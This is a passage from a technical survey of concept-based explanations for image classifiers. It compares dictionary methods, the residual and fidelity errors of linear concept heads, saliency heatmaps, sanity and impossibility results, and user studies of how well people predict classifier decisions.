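Since neither remedy is complete, a model needs a control experiment, such as the random-word test. Another option is to shuffle the concept labels before training and measure the remaining accuracy. Shuffling a concept's labels across all images destroys any connection with the class, so any remaining accuracy comes from the kind of recovery that the random-projection theorem describes. Shuffling them only among images of the same class keeps that connection but makes the labels wrong for individual photographs. If accuracy hardly changes after within-class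 shuffling, the model needed only the frequency of each concept in each class. These tests can show that accuracy is no evidence for the labels, but showing that the labels are right takes human annotations or edited images.

Debole and colleagues note that it is unclear whether developers should avoid leakage at all costs, because in some settings it has made models more robust when users correct their concepts. It also lets a model stay accurate when the concept list is incomplete, as on PartImageNet. Accepting leakage is therefore reasonable when users mainly want good predictions and the option to correct concepts. But these benefits do not help someone who reads the coefficients as reasons, because a leaky score's coefficient covers both the named concept and whatever else the score contains, and the reader cannot separate the two.

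## Whether the linear model explains the original network

Even if every pattern score tracks its label and leaks no other information, the coefficients can describe a different classifier from the one in use. The risk depends on whether the developer rewrote the network's own head in terms of patterns or fitted a new head.

### The part that patterns leave out

A dictionary rarely rebuilds activations exactly. Call the missing part the residual, $r$:

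$$a = \sum_j s_j d_j + r$$

Substituting this into the network's head gives its logit with no approximation:

$$\ell_k = b_k + \sum_j (v_k\cdot d_j)\,s_j + v_k\cdot r$$

The coefficients $v_k\cdot d_j$ come from rewriting the network's own head. The term $v_k\cdot r$ is the part of the logit that the patterns do not explain. ICE lists contributions computed from coefficients of this kind. *A Unifying Framework of Concept-based Explainable AI with Completeness Guarantees* (Kůr, Kukučka and colleagues, 2026) shows that these contributions and the bias add up to the logit of the rebuilt activations, which may differ from the network's actual logit.

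A refitted head has no residual term. Training picks the coefficients that best match the labels or the network's outputs, and if the residual tends to accompany a pattern, that pattern's coefficient absorbs its effect. Take an invented network with three activations, which measure stripes, grass and an upright mane:

$$\ell = -2.0 + 1.0\,a_{\text{stripes}} + 1.5\,a_{\text{grass}} + 2.0\,a_{\text{mane}}$$

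The dictionary contains only stripes and grass, so the mane ends up in the residual. In the training photographs, striped animals always have an upright mane and other animals never do. A new head fitted to the network's logits is then

$$\ell' = -2.0 + 3.0\,s_{\text{stripes}} + 1.5\,s_{\text{grass}}$$

With each feature either present (1) or absent (0), the "zebra" logits are:

| Photograph | Network | Refitted head | Rewritten head without the residual |
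|---|---|---|---|
| Zebra in grass | +2.5 | +2.5 | +0.5 |
| Zebra on sand | +1.0 | +1.0 | −1.0 |
| Horse in grass | −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Horse on sand | −2.0 | −2.0 | −2.0 |
| Striped tent on sand | −1.0 | +1.0 | −1.0 |

The refitted head matches the network on all four animals, even though it ranks stripes above grass and the network weights grass more heavily. This mistake shows only on the tent, which the refitted head classifies as a zebra. The rewritten coefficients are correct but incomplete, and an analyst can tell from their wrong prediction for the zebra on sand that the dictionary lacks something.

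*Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) describes a dispute of this kind outside computer vision. COMPAS is a proprietary score that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will be arrested again. Journalists at ProPublica fitted a linear model to the scores, found that race had an effect even after allowing for age and criminal history, and accused COMPAS of depending on race. Rudin replies that COMPAS seems to be non-linear, so the race coefficient may only have compensated for effects of age and criminal history that a linear model could not capture. The journalists' model could predict the scores well without using the same features as COMPAS.

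### A small residual can matter more than a large one

Kůr and colleagues relate three errors, each averaged over images as a root mean square. The reconstruction error is the size of the residual. The fidelity error is the gap between the network's outputs and the outputs its head gives for the rebuilt activations. The model completeness error is the smallest gap that any function of the pattern scores could achieve. They satisfy

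$$E_{\text{completeness}} \le E_{\text{fidelity}} \le L \cdot E_{\text{reconstruction}}$$

where $L$ is the largest factor by which the head can stretch a vector.

The first inequality implies that the best possible refit always matches the network at least as closely as rewriting does. A developer who picks the explanation that matches the network most closely will therefore tend to pick refits, including ones with wrong coefficients like the one in the table.

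The second inequality guarantees that a perfect reconstruction reproduces the network perfectly. For imperfect reconstructions the bound can be very loose, because the residual's effect depends on its direction as well as its length. Suppose the head's weights for "zebra" minus its weights for "horse" are $(10, 0)$. A residual of $(0.3, 0)$ changes the gap between the two logits by 3, while the longer residual $(0, 5)$ does not change it.

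Ordinary matrix factorisation treats both directions alike. Bhusal, Rampazzi and colleagues (2025), in *FACE*, add a term that penalises changes in the prediction:

$$\min_{U,V\ge 0}\ \tfrac12\lVert A-UV^\top\rVert_F^2 + \lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(p\,\Vert\,q), \qquad \mathrm{KL}(p\,\Vert\,q)=\sum_k p_k\log\frac{p_k}{q_k}$$

Here $p$ contains the network's class probabilities for the original activations, and $q$ contains those for the rebuilt activations. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, KL, is zero when $p$ and $q$ are identical. The network's head stays fixed, so the rewritten coefficients are still coefficients of the original head.

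The researchers compared FACE with ICE and CRAFT on a ResNet-34, using 25 patterns per class and only images that the network classified correctly. COCO is a collection of images of everyday scenes. Lower scores are better on both measures.

| Images | Measure | ICE | CRAFT | FACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, 10 classes | Reconstruction error | 0.296 | 0.451 | 0.497 |
| ImageNet, 10 classes | KL | 0.359 | 0.240 | 0.220 |
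| COCO, 5 classes | Reconstruction error | 0.308 | 0.457 | 0.462 |
| COCO, 5 classes | KL | 0.596 | 0.600 | 0.458 |
| Celebrities, 4 attributes | Reconstruction error | 0.148 | 0.498 | 0.375 |
| Celebrities, 4 attributes | KL | 0.212 | 0.110 | 0.021 |

On ImageNet, the method with the smallest reconstruction error changes the predictions most. Accuracy on a single class can drop severely. With CRAFT's rebuilt activations, the network still recognised only 40% of the images in the "train" class.

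FACE includes KL in its training loss, so its lower KL is expected, and the remaining differences between the linear model's probabilities and the original network's are not negligible. By Pinsker's inequality, the absolute differences add up to at most $\sqrt{2\,\mathrm{KL}}$. With a KL of 0.22, one class's probability could still be off by as much as 33 percentage points. On ImageNet and COCO, giving the KL term too much weight led to patterns that did worse in deletion and insertion tests.

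For the attribute "gray hair", CRAFT's top-ranked pattern showed hair, while FACE's showed facial features. Bhusal and colleagues conclude that the network relies on the face. FACE's low KL divergence on the celebrity images makes its explanation more credible, but a different dictionary divides the same logit differently, so the top-ranked pattern always depends on the dictionary as well as the network.

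### Hybrid models

Some developers restore the missing information by letting the raw activations bypass the concepts:

$$\ell_k = b_k + \sum_j w_{kj}s_j + q_k\cdot a$$

Kůr and colleagues note that post-hoc concept bottleneck models, which add concepts to an already trained backbone, can include a residual branch of this kind. The branch can recover accuracy, but it also affects how to read the coefficients. If the activations move one unit along the stripe direction and the stripe score rises by 1, the logit changes by

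$$w_{k,\text{stripes}} + q_k\cdot d_{\text{stripes}}$$

If stripes have a coefficient of +3 and a branch term of −2, their actual effect is +1, so listing only the $w_{kj}$ would overstate it threefold. Developers can prevent this by keeping $q_k$ orthogonal to every pattern direction. They should also report how many predictions change when they switch the branch off, because a branch with unrestricted access to the activations can determine nearly all of the model's output even though the explanation is given in terms of the concepts.

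Rewritten heads have a milder version of the problem because an L1 penalty makes pattern scores too small. For example, some of the stripes in an image stay in the residual, so the listed contribution of stripes is too low.

### When the linear model is the classifier

The linear model does not need to explain the original network if the developer replaces the network's old head with it, because its coefficients are then the decision rule in use. An auditor examining a system that someone else runs cannot make this replacement.

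Rudin argues that high-stakes decisions call for interpretable models because a separate explanation of a black box must be wrong somewhere. If it matched the black box perfectly, nobody would need the black box. An explanation that agrees with the black box 90% of the time is wrong for 10% of the decisions, and users cannot know which ones. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) restates Rudin's resulting policy that nobody should use a black box for a decision that deeply affects lives without proving that no interpretable model is about as accurate.

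Rudin expects such a proof to be rare. A finite dataset usually allows many different models of similar accuracy, and if there are enough of them, at least one is probably interpretable. A model with three rules about age and past crimes predicts repeat arrests as accurately as COMPAS, which uses more than 130 inputs. For images, Rudin's example is the prototype network, which actually computes its output from a weighted sum of similarities to image parts. Rudin reports that these networks are roughly as accurate as the networks they are based on.

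The accuracy argument is most convincing when the inputs are already meaningful, such as age and past crimes. With photographs, the mechanistic concept bottleneck model still loses some accuracy when its explanations are short, most of all on skin lesions. The claim that explanations must be wrong does not apply to a rewritten head that shows its residual, because it accounts for the logit exactly, with one part left unexplained.

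*FaCT* objects that replacing the original network with a concept bottleneck or prototype network leaves a feature extractor that "is still uninterpretable". A head with five readable coefficients per class may use scores from a backbone with 25 million weights, so most of the opaque computation happens before the scores are produced. The coefficients can still be useful. A doctor can see that "bone spur" raised the grade, look for the spur in the x-ray, and correct the score if it isn't there. But the doctor cannot see why the backbone detected a spur. If the score responds to something else, the coefficients still show exactly how it affected the grade, but wrongly attribute that effect to a spur.

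### Agreement and completeness

If the original network stays in use, the developer has to measure how well the linear model matches it. The simplest measure is agreement, the share of images for which both predict the same class. Two classifiers that are each right on 90% of images can disagree on 20% if they make their mistakes on different ones, so equal accuracy doesn't establish agreement. Agreement doesn't measure confidence, however. Bhusal and colleagues found that CRAFT and ICE preserved the correct label for the dog breed "English springer" but shifted the probabilities considerably. A refitted head can also match the original network's classes and probabilities with the wrong coefficients, unless the test set contains something like the striped tent.

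Yeh, Kim and colleagues (2019), in *On Completeness-aware Concept-Based Explanations in Deep Neural Networks*, ask whether a set of patterns carries enough information for the prediction. They train a small network to turn pattern scores back into activations, feed the result to the remaining layers of the original network, and compute

$$\eta = \frac{\text{accuracy from pattern scores} - \text{chance}}{\text{accuracy of the original network} - \text{chance}}$$

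If the original network classifies 90% of images correctly, predictions from the pattern scores are correct for 74% and guessing is correct for 10%, then the completeness is (74 − 10)/(90 − 10), or 0.8.

A set of patterns can be incomplete even if every pattern in it affects the network's output. Suppose a network detects ten independent patterns, each present in half the images, and outputs "yes" when an odd number of them are present. Any nine of these patterns together have a completeness of zero, because knowing which of the nine are present still leaves "yes" and "no" equally likely.

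In the same example, all ten patterns together have a completeness of 1, yet a logistic regression on them would give every one a coefficient of zero, since no single pattern makes "yes" more likely. Completeness measures only whether some function of the scores can recover the prediction, not necessarily a weighted sum.

The score also compares accuracy on the true labels, so patterns can score 1 even if they lead to different mistakes from the network's. And because Yeh and colleagues train the mapping back to activations, it can use any information in the pattern scores, including leaked information. A large enough set of the random concepts of Srivastava and colleagues would be complete. Yeh and colleagues point out that a high score for patterns people cannot understand may mean that the network relies on something hard to explain.

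### Inserting and deleting patterns

Agreement and completeness measure the quality of a whole set of patterns. Bhusal and colleagues test the ranking within the set using the deletion and insertion tests, but they track accuracy instead of the logit. The deletion score is the area above the accuracy curve, so it is high when accuracy falls steeply. The insertion score is high when accuracy recovers quickly as patterns are added back to blank activations.

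These tests can show differences between dictionaries that agreement cannot. *Naming the Concepts Classifiers Rely On* (Akash, Bhusal and colleagues, 2026) introduces language-anchored decomposition, which names patterns without changing the network. For each class, a language model proposes 25 short visual concepts, such as "pointy ears" for a cat. To locate them, the method draws a small red circle at each position of a grid over the image and uses CLIP to measure how well the marked image matches each phrase. It treats these similarities as fixed pattern scores and learns only the directions that best rebuild the network's activations from them.

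The researchers compared this method with earlier ones on a ResNet-34 and 500 ImageNet classes. The method in the second row uses the same activations but learns the scores freely, as ordinary matrix factorisation does.

| Method | Agreement | Deletion | Insertion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language-anchored decomposition | 1.000 | 0.902 | 0.973 |
| The same with learned scores | 1.000 | 0.507 | 0.942 |
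| ICE | 0.997 | 0.545 | 0.907 |
| CRAFT | 0.976 | 0.808 | 0.918 |
| FACE | 0.998 | 0.939 | 0.952 |

Removing the language anchor leaves agreement at 1.000 but almost halves the deletion score. Akash and colleagues conclude that the anchor guides the method towards directions the classifier uses. On retinal photographs, with a network that diagnoses eye diseases, their method had the highest deletion score, 0.954 compared with 0.863 for FACE.

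The deletion score partly measures how concentrated the evidence is, which depends on the dictionary, so a low score doesn't necessarily mean that the dictionary misrepresents the network. Suppose "cat" leads by 6 points. One dictionary might assign the whole lead to a single pattern, while another might spread it over 20 patterns worth 0.3 each. If both rebuild the activations perfectly, both explain the same logits exactly, but deleting the top pattern removes the lead only with the first dictionary.

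Deletion can also push activations outside their normal range. Setting "fur" to zero while leaving the ears and whiskers in place may produce activations that no photograph would. A linear head's arithmetic still holds, but the head was never trained on such an input. At an earlier layer, the remaining layers are non-linear and may respond erratically, so accuracy may collapse because the activations are abnormal rather than because fur is important. Insertion has this problem from the start because it begins with blank activations, which a real photograph does not produce. Replacing a score with one from another photograph, instead of zero, would at least keep each score realistic.

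When the method explains a new image with named concepts, it solves for the scores that best rebuild the activations and no longer uses CLIP's similarities, so the score for "pointy ears" may not reflect whether the image shows pointy ears. The percentage displayed beside each concept is its share of the rebuilt activations, not its contribution to the logit. A concept can make up a third of the activations and contribute nothing to the logit because its coefficient is zero.

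### Tracing contributions through a specially built network

*FaCT* avoids the residual by putting a sparse autoencoder inside the classifier and passing only the rebuilt activations on to the later layers. It also uses an unusual kind of network, called B-cos, to trace contributions through those layers. A B-cos layer has no bias, and each of its units computes

$$|\cos(w,x)|^{B-1}\,(\hat w\cdot x)$$

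where $x$ is the input, $\hat w$ is the unit's weight vector scaled to length 1, and $B$ is a constant that sets how strongly the layer favours inputs aligned with its weights. For any one image, the cosine factor is just a number, so the layer acts as a matrix multiplication. A stack of such layers collapses into a single matrix, and each logit is exactly a sum of concept contributions:

$$\ell_k = \sum_j \tilde w_{kj}(s)\,s_j$$

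The sum is exact even for concepts from an early layer. The same method traces each concept score back to the pixels, which partly answers the objection that the feature extractor remains opaque.

The weights $\tilde w_{kj}(s)$ change from image to image, so *FaCT* does not generally provide one fixed coefficient per concept and class. A concept's exact contribution also doesn't predict how much the logit will change if the concept is removed. Removing a concept that contributes 2 to the logit changes the weights of the other concepts, so the logit may fall by more or less than 2.

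Deleting concepts in order of their contributions lowered the logit and the accuracy faster than deleting them in order of gradients or Sobol indices, especially at early layers. At one middle layer, accuracy collapsed after only a few deletions. The researchers traced this to a small group of concepts that contribute to every decision, regardless of class. When they protected that group from deletion, contributions still gave the best ranking.

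*FaCT*'s accuracy on ImageNet was less than three points below that of the same B-cos networks without autoencoders. However, most users would have to adopt a B-cos network to use it, so someone who needs to explain an ordinary ResNet already in use would have to replace that network.

### Checking features against image regions

The deletion tests described so far edit only activations. *VisionLogic* (Geng, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) also edits the image. The method uses the network's own final activations, which it calls features, so there is no dictionary and no residual. It sorts the features by their contribution to the predicted class, then adds them one at a time to the logits of all classes until the originally predicted class has the highest logit. The median number of features needed was one for a ResNet-50, three for a vision transformer (ViT), four for ConvNeXt and seven for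 Swin.

These short lists make decisions look simpler than they are. Suppose three features add 3, 2 and 2 to the "zebra" logit, and a fourth adds 6 to "horse". The network chooses "zebra" by 7 to 6. The procedure stops after the first feature, when "zebra" leads by 3 to 0. That feature reproduces the prediction, but the list omits the strong evidence for "horse" and so doesn't show how close the decision was.

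To connect a feature with something visible, the method sets a threshold at the feature's lowest value among the training images of that class for which it was selected, or at the highest value if the values are negative. It uses a heatmap to estimate where the feature is responding, blurs that region, and checks whether the feature crosses the threshold. If it doesn't, the method enlarges the region.

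On 100 test images per network, this search succeeded for 99.3% of the features in the ViT and 89.9% in the ResNet. But on the ResNet, blurring randomly placed rectangles of about the same area succeeded 81.4% of the time. The accepted regions covered a median of 46% of the image with the guided search and 61% with the random one. Blurring nearly half an image will switch off many features wherever the blur falls, so the ResNet figure is only modest evidence that the highlighted region is the right one. Geng and colleagues acknowledge that blurred images differ from normal ones and that a feature may react to the blur itself.

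The paper's study of 465 people is better evidence that its explanations carry information about the network. Participants saw example images with the network's outputs, some with explanations and some without, then predicted its output for new images. With the paper's explanations, accuracy was 25% higher than with none for huskies and wolves and 10% higher for otters and beavers, but 2% lower for two kinds of fox. CRAFT's explanations did not raise accuracy in any of the three tasks.

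### Agreement with a probe

High agreement is little evidence that a linear model explains the original network if the comparison leaves that network out. In *Learning a Unified Cross-Model Semantic Dictionary via Gated Bottleneck Sparse Autoencoders*, Zhu and Luo (2026) trained one dictionary for a ViT, SigLIP and DINOv2, with some patterns shared and others specific to each network. When they kept only the ten most important shared patterns for each image, the predicted class matched the full dictionary's prediction in 62–88% of cases, depending on the network. When they removed those ten patterns instead, it matched in 26–48% of cases.

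The agreement of up to 88% with ten patterns is between two outputs of a linear probe, both computed from rebuilt activations. It does not show that ten patterns explain that share of the original network's decisions. Zhu and Luo put each network's activations through a fixed random projection, which gave all three networks the same number of dimensions, and trained a new linear probe to predict ImageNet classes from the result. They then gave the probe activations rebuilt from the dictionary, which captures about 60% of the variance, and used its predictions as the reference.

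The ten patterns could disagree with the network's own decisions on many images. If the reference matched those decisions on 80% of images, the ten patterns could match them on as few as 68%. Zhu and Luo also ranked the patterns by contribution to the logit of the correct class, which improves the result by favouring that class when only ten remain.

Another experiment shows how far rebuilt activations can depart from the originals. New linear heads reached 86% accuracy on activations rebuilt from the shared patterns, compared with an average of 76% on the projected activations. The rebuilt activations may be more useful for classification, but the higher accuracy is evidence about the new heads, not about how the original networks decide. A direct test would take a network with its own ImageNet head and compare that head's predictions from the original activations with its predictions from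 the ten patterns.

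## Concept coefficients compared with saliency heatmaps

A saliency heatmap comes directly from the original network, so there is no need to check whether a substitute model matches it. But a heatmap only shows where the evidence lies in one photograph, while a list of coefficients shows which visual patterns count as evidence.

### How heatmaps are computed

The simplest heatmap is the input gradient. For each pixel $x_p$, it records how fast the logit changes when that pixel changes slightly:

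$$E_p = \frac{\partial \ell_k}{\partial x_p}$$

The overlay usually shows the size of the gradient and ignores its sign. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) describes several refinements. SmoothGrad makes the map less speckled by averaging the gradients over noisy copies of the image. Guided Backpropagation discards negative values as the gradient passes back through each ReLU, which gives much sharper pictures. Gradient times input and integrated gradients work on pixels just as they do on pattern scores, usually with a black image as the baseline.

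Occlusion needs no gradients. The analyst covers one patch of the image with a plain square, records how far the logit falls, moves the square along and repeats. A 224×224 image divided into 16×16 patches takes 196 runs of the network. The result depends on the size and colour of the square.

Class activation mapping works on the backbone's last feature map, which holds one coarse grid of values for each activation. Its inventors designed it for networks that average each grid to a single number and pass those numbers to a linear head. At every position $p$, the method multiplies the local values $s_j(p)$ by the head's coefficients and adds them up:

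$$M_k(p) = \sum_j w_{kj}\,s_j(p)$$

Grad-CAM extends this to other convolutional networks by replacing the coefficients with average gradients over the grid's $P$ positions. It also sets negative results to zero:

$$\alpha_{kj} = \frac{1}{P}\sum_p \frac{\partial \ell_k}{\partial s_j(p)}, \qquad G_k(p) = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_j \alpha_{kj}\,s_j(p)\Big)$$

Both methods then enlarge the grid, often only 7 by 7, to the size of the photograph.

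### Two summaries of one sum

The formula for class activation mapping works equally well if each $s_j(p)$ is the local score of a discovered pattern. When a linear head takes the average of each pattern's map, the logit is

$$\ell_k = b_k + \sum_j w_{kj}\Big(\frac{1}{P}\sum_p s_j(p)\Big) = b_k + \sum_j\sum_p \frac{w_{kj}\,s_j(p)}{P}$$

The double sum has one term for every pattern at every position. Adding the terms over patterns gives the class activation map divided by $P$, while adding them over positions gives the list of contributions.

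In an invented example, a classifier head has "zebra" coefficients of +4 for stripes and −4 for orange fur. The image is a close-up of a tiger's face, divided into a 2 by 2 grid. Stripes score 1.0 at the top left and 0.5 at the top right, where the fur is white. Orange fur scores 1.0 at the top left and 0.2 at the bottom left. Each entry in the table is a coefficient times a local score, divided by four.

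| | Top left | Top right | Bottom left | Bottom right | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stripes | +1.0 | +0.5 | 0 | 0 | +1.5 |
| Orange fur | −1.0 | 0 | −0.2 | 0 | −1.2 |
| Heatmap | 0 | +0.5 | −0.2 | 0 | +0.3 |

The stripes and the orange fur at the top left are the strongest evidence on each side, but they cancel, so the heatmap is blank there. The list of contributions includes both but doesn't show where they are in the photograph.

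Grad-CAM loses a little more information. With this kind of head, every gradient equals $w_{kj}/P$, so Grad-CAM reproduces the bottom row but replaces −0.2 with zero. Its values then add up to 0.5 instead of the logit, and the heatmap no longer shows the evidence against "zebra".

The identity holds only when each pattern's score is an average over positions. It fails for a head that takes each pattern's best match, as ProtoPNet does, and for CLIP's single list of activations, which has no positions. The identity still holds if the scores are standardised, because that only shifts the whole heatmap by a constant. The positions are less exact than they look in the overlay, because each cell of a late feature map responds to a large part of the photograph.

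### Randomisation tests

A convincing heatmap may depend little on what the network has learned. To test this, Adebayo and colleagues reset the weights of an Inception v3 network to random values in 17 stages, from the head down, and checked whether the heatmaps changed. They also trained small networks on shuffled labels until the networks had memorised more than 95% of the training images, then compared their heatmaps with those of networks trained on the true labels.

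Input gradients and Grad-CAM changed substantially in both tests. Guided Backpropagation did not change with the random weights, and neither did Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies the Guided Backpropagation map by the Grad-CAM map.

With integrated gradients and gradient times input, the outline of a bird remained visible after the researchers had randomised several stages of the network, but the signed values lost all correlation with the original ones almost as soon as the top layers were random. The outline survives because these methods multiply by the image. The product is zero wherever a pixel is zero, as in the black background of a handwritten digit, whatever the network computes. An edge detector, which uses no network, produced very similar pictures.

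Later papers sometimes overstate this result. For example, Grobrügge, Kühl and colleagues cite it in *Towards Human-Understandable Multi-Dimensional Concept Discovery* as showing that saliency maps are independent of the model, which is true of only some of the methods tested.

*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) questions even the failures on the weight test, because it finds that the outcome depends on the images. It proposes testing on pictures that contain two objects, only one of which determines the label. On these pictures, plain gradients and Guided Backpropagation both highlighted the right object, and their maps looked clearly different from those of a random network. In an ordinary photograph with one object, the maps for a trained network and a random one may both highlight that object because nothing else has strong edges.

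Newer methods routinely report results on the weight test. The wavelet-based method in *One Wave To Explain Them All* (2024) passes it on a ResNet-18, and *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) passes it with HiT, a transformer designed to be interpretable patch by patch. Passing does not guarantee that a heatmap is accurate, because the heatmap could depend on every weight in the network and still highlight the wrong region.

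### Impossibility results

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves a limit on attribution methods that are complete and linear. A method is complete if its attributions add up to the difference between the model's output and its baseline value. It is linear if, when the model is a sum of separate functions, one per input, each input's attribution depends only on its own function. SHAP and integrated gradients have both properties.

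Attributions that satisfy completeness can be the same for networks that respond differently to a small change in the input. Suppose a network's only input is a pixel with brightness 0.8, the baseline is black, and the logit is 0 for black and 2 for the actual pixel. Completeness requires the attribution to be 2 whether the logit rises steadily past brightness 0.8, levels off at brightness 0.5, or climbs to 3 and is already falling at 0.8. Brightening the pixel slightly would raise the logit in the first case, leave it unchanged in the second, and lower it in the third.

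The theorem covers any class of models that can represent simple piecewise linear functions, which includes ordinary neural networks. For any two kinds of local behaviour a user wants to tell apart, the class contains models that behave differently but have the same attribution. Any test based on the attribution alone therefore satisfies

$$\text{specificity} \le 1 - \text{sensitivity}$$

which is no better than guessing. Sensitivity and specificity here are worst cases over all the models, so trained networks might still be better behaved.

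Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten networks on each of eight datasets, three of them collections of small images. They changed one input at a time by up to 10% of its range and tested whether the attributions predicted the direction of the effect and whether it was large. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to random guessing almost everywhere. Plain gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better on tabular data, but every method was close to guessing on images. The image tests changed single pixels and did not include Grad-CAM, so they are weaker evidence about the broad regions that people usually look at in a heatmap.

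This limitation doesn't apply to linear models, because all these methods describe them exactly. A user can therefore predict from a pattern's contribution to a linear head what will happen when the pattern's score changes. The user can't predict the effect of changing the photograph in the same way, because a nonlinear backbone computes the score. To study those effects, Bilodeau and colleagues recommend running the network on many altered inputs. In one calculation for ten pixels, about 20,000 runs were enough to detect over 90% of meaningful effects with no false alarms, provided the output cannot change too steeply.

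*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) shows that attributions to single features fail even on very simple functions if just one group of features is correlated. It also proves that attributions to groups of features can succeed, which is a reason to prefer regions or patterns to pixels.

A more recent theorem applies to both pattern coefficients and heatmaps. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that when features are collinear, no ranking of them can be faithful, stable and complete. For example, the coefficients of two near-duplicate stripe patterns can swap from one training run to the next. A ranking faithful to each model then has to change between runs, so keeping it fixed makes it wrong about one of the models. The only alternative is to leave the two patterns unranked, which makes the ranking incomplete. The theorem also covers regression with an L1 penalty, so making a head sparse enough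 to read does not solve the problem.

### What heatmaps do well

Heatmaps remain attractive because they are easy to produce. Grad-CAM needs one forward pass through the network and a partial backward pass. Occlusion works even when an auditor can only submit pictures and read the outputs. Neither method requires a new head, a dictionary or a collection of labelled concepts, and neither can lower the classifier's accuracy. The evidence against heatmaps is also uneven. Grad-CAM passed the randomisation tests, and Bilodeau and colleagues prove that a plain gradient correctly identifies whether a small enough change to an input matters.

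### What users learn from heatmaps

*What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (Colin, Fel and colleagues, 2021) tested whether heatmaps help people predict a classifier's decisions. Each of the 1,150 online participants received one kind of explanation for one task. In each of three rounds, participants studied five images with the classifier's outputs and heatmaps, then predicted its outputs for seven new images without heatmaps.

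The first classifier distinguished huskies from wolves using the background. The second separated two families of leaves that most people cannot tell apart. The third was a ResNet-50 shown pictures of kit foxes and red foxes, half of which it had misclassified. The table gives participants' accuracy divided by the accuracy of people who saw no heatmaps, combined over the three rounds.

| Heatmap | Huskies and wolves | Leaves | Foxes |
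|---|---|---|---|
| Input gradient | 1.06 | 1.13* | 1.00 |
| Gradient times input | 1.06 | 1.05 | 0.95 |
| Integrated gradients | 1.15 | 1.11* | 0.98 |
| SmoothGrad | 1.20* | 1.13* | 0.93 |
| Grad-CAM | 1.34* | 1.10 | 0.90 |
| Occlusion | 1.22* | 1.10 | 0.92 |
| Map made without the classifier | 0.95 | 1.02 | 0.94 |

An asterisk marks a statistically significant improvement. Heatmaps clearly helped people notice that a classifier was using the background. After the last round, people who had seen Grad-CAM heatmaps predicted 84% of the classifier's decisions on huskies and wolves, compared with 63% for those who had seen none. No method helped on foxes.

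Scores on the deletion test did not predict which heatmaps would be useful, and the maps that scored as most faithful were among the least useful. Colin and colleagues think the problem is that a heatmap shows where to look but not what to look for. They found that heatmaps were less useful when the highlighted regions of the two classes looked alike, but a correlation across three tasks is weak evidence for their explanation.

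That is probably not the whole problem. The explanations from CRAFT and *VisionLogic* name or illustrate patterns, but neither kind helped people predict a classifier's decisions on foxes.

Users also need to recognise when a classifier is wrong. *HIVE* (Kim, Meister and colleagues, 2021) tested this in 19 studies with 50 online participants each. It compared Grad-CAM with BagNet, which computes class scores from small image regions and displays them as a heatmap, and with two systems based on part prototypes, ProtoPNet and ProtoTree. ProtoTree arranges its prototypes in a decision tree.

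In one task, participants saw a prediction with its explanation and judged whether the prediction was correct. In another, they saw explanations for four possible classes, without the class names, and picked the correct one. Guessing would succeed 25% of the time. These are the results for bird photographs:

| Method | Wrong predictions that people believed | Right class picked when the model was right | Right class picked when the model was wrong |
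|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 67.2% | 71.2% | 26.4% |
| BagNet | 57.6% | 45.6% | 32.0% |
| ProtoPNet | 53.6% | 54.5% | – |
| ProtoTree | 62.8% | 33.8% | – |

Participants believed most of the wrong predictions, whichever explanation they saw. Grad-CAM helped them pick the right class when the network was right, but they did no better than guessing when the network was wrong. They still valued explanations. On average, they would have given up a model with explanations only if one without them was 6.2 percentage points more accurate in low-risk uses, or 10.9 points in high-risk uses.

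These studies don't show how well people read coefficients. To keep the task manageable, Kim and colleagues showed participants ProtoPNet's matches between prototypes and image regions but left out the similarity scores and weights. *On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* (2023) criticises this omission because it hides how the model reaches its decision. The paper adds that fine-grained human ratings of vague qualities are unreliable.

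### How many concepts people can handle

Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues tested weighted sums of concepts directly in *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations* (2022). They fitted a logistic regression to reproduce a scene classifier's decisions from objects that human annotators had marked. One explanation for "bedroom" had 37 terms, starting with +4.2 for a bed and −1.5 for a coffee table.

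In the user study, 125 participants marked which concepts they could see in a photograph. The interface added up the coefficients for each of four possible scenes, and the scene with the highest total counted as the participant's prediction of the model's output. A comparison group saw ten example images per scene instead.

| Explanation | Median time per image | Share of concepts recognised | Model's output predicted |
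|---|---|---|---|
| 8 concepts | 17.4 s | 71.7% | 64.8% |
| 16 concepts | 27.5 s | 61.0% | 63.2% |
| 32 concepts | 46.2 s | 56.8% | 63.6% |
| Example images | 11.6 s | – | 60.0% |

The researchers used only photographs for which the annotators' labels led to the model's prediction, so anyone who marked every concept as the annotators had would have scored 100%. All the errors in the first three rows therefore come from participants disagreeing with the annotators about what was in the picture. The lead over example images is small compared with the variation between participants, whose scores had standard deviations of 22 to 30 percentage points.

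When asked to weigh simplicity against accuracy, 82% of participants preferred explanations with 8, 16 or 32 concepts, and 6% wanted 64. Ramaswamy and colleagues recommend using fewer than 32 concepts. The sparse heads with about five coefficients per class are well below that limit. Their short lists have shown some benefit, since Wong and colleagues' annotators predicted a sparse head's choices far better than a dense head's.

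The same paper reports two problems that shorter lists do not solve. First, the explanations depended heavily on the annotated photographs used to fit them. For the same classifier, the top concepts for "hockey arena" were grandstand, goal, ice rink and scoreboard with one collection, but plaything and road with another. Heatmaps avoid this problem because they need no annotated collection.

The second is that many concepts were harder to learn than the classes they were supposed to explain. The median average precision, adjusted for how common each item is, was 7.6% for the general concepts and 37.5% for the scenes. For birds, it was 2.3% for attributes and 65.9% for species. A network that recognises bathrooms more easily than toilets, showers or bathtubs probably does not identify bathrooms by first detecting those objects.

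Grobrügge and colleagues tested how well 41 people could recognise patterns that algorithms had discovered. Participants saw a highlighted region and assigned it to one of five patterns from the same class. They chose correctly 70% of the time with the researchers' own method, HU-MCD, compared with 43% for ACE and 31% for MCD, an earlier method that doesn't divide images into segments. They also found 67% of HU-MCD's patterns recognisable, compared with 46% of ACE's and 50% of MCD's. The discovery method thus strongly affects whether people understand a pattern, though the study did not ask participants to predict the classifier's decisions.

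### Editing a classifier through its coefficients

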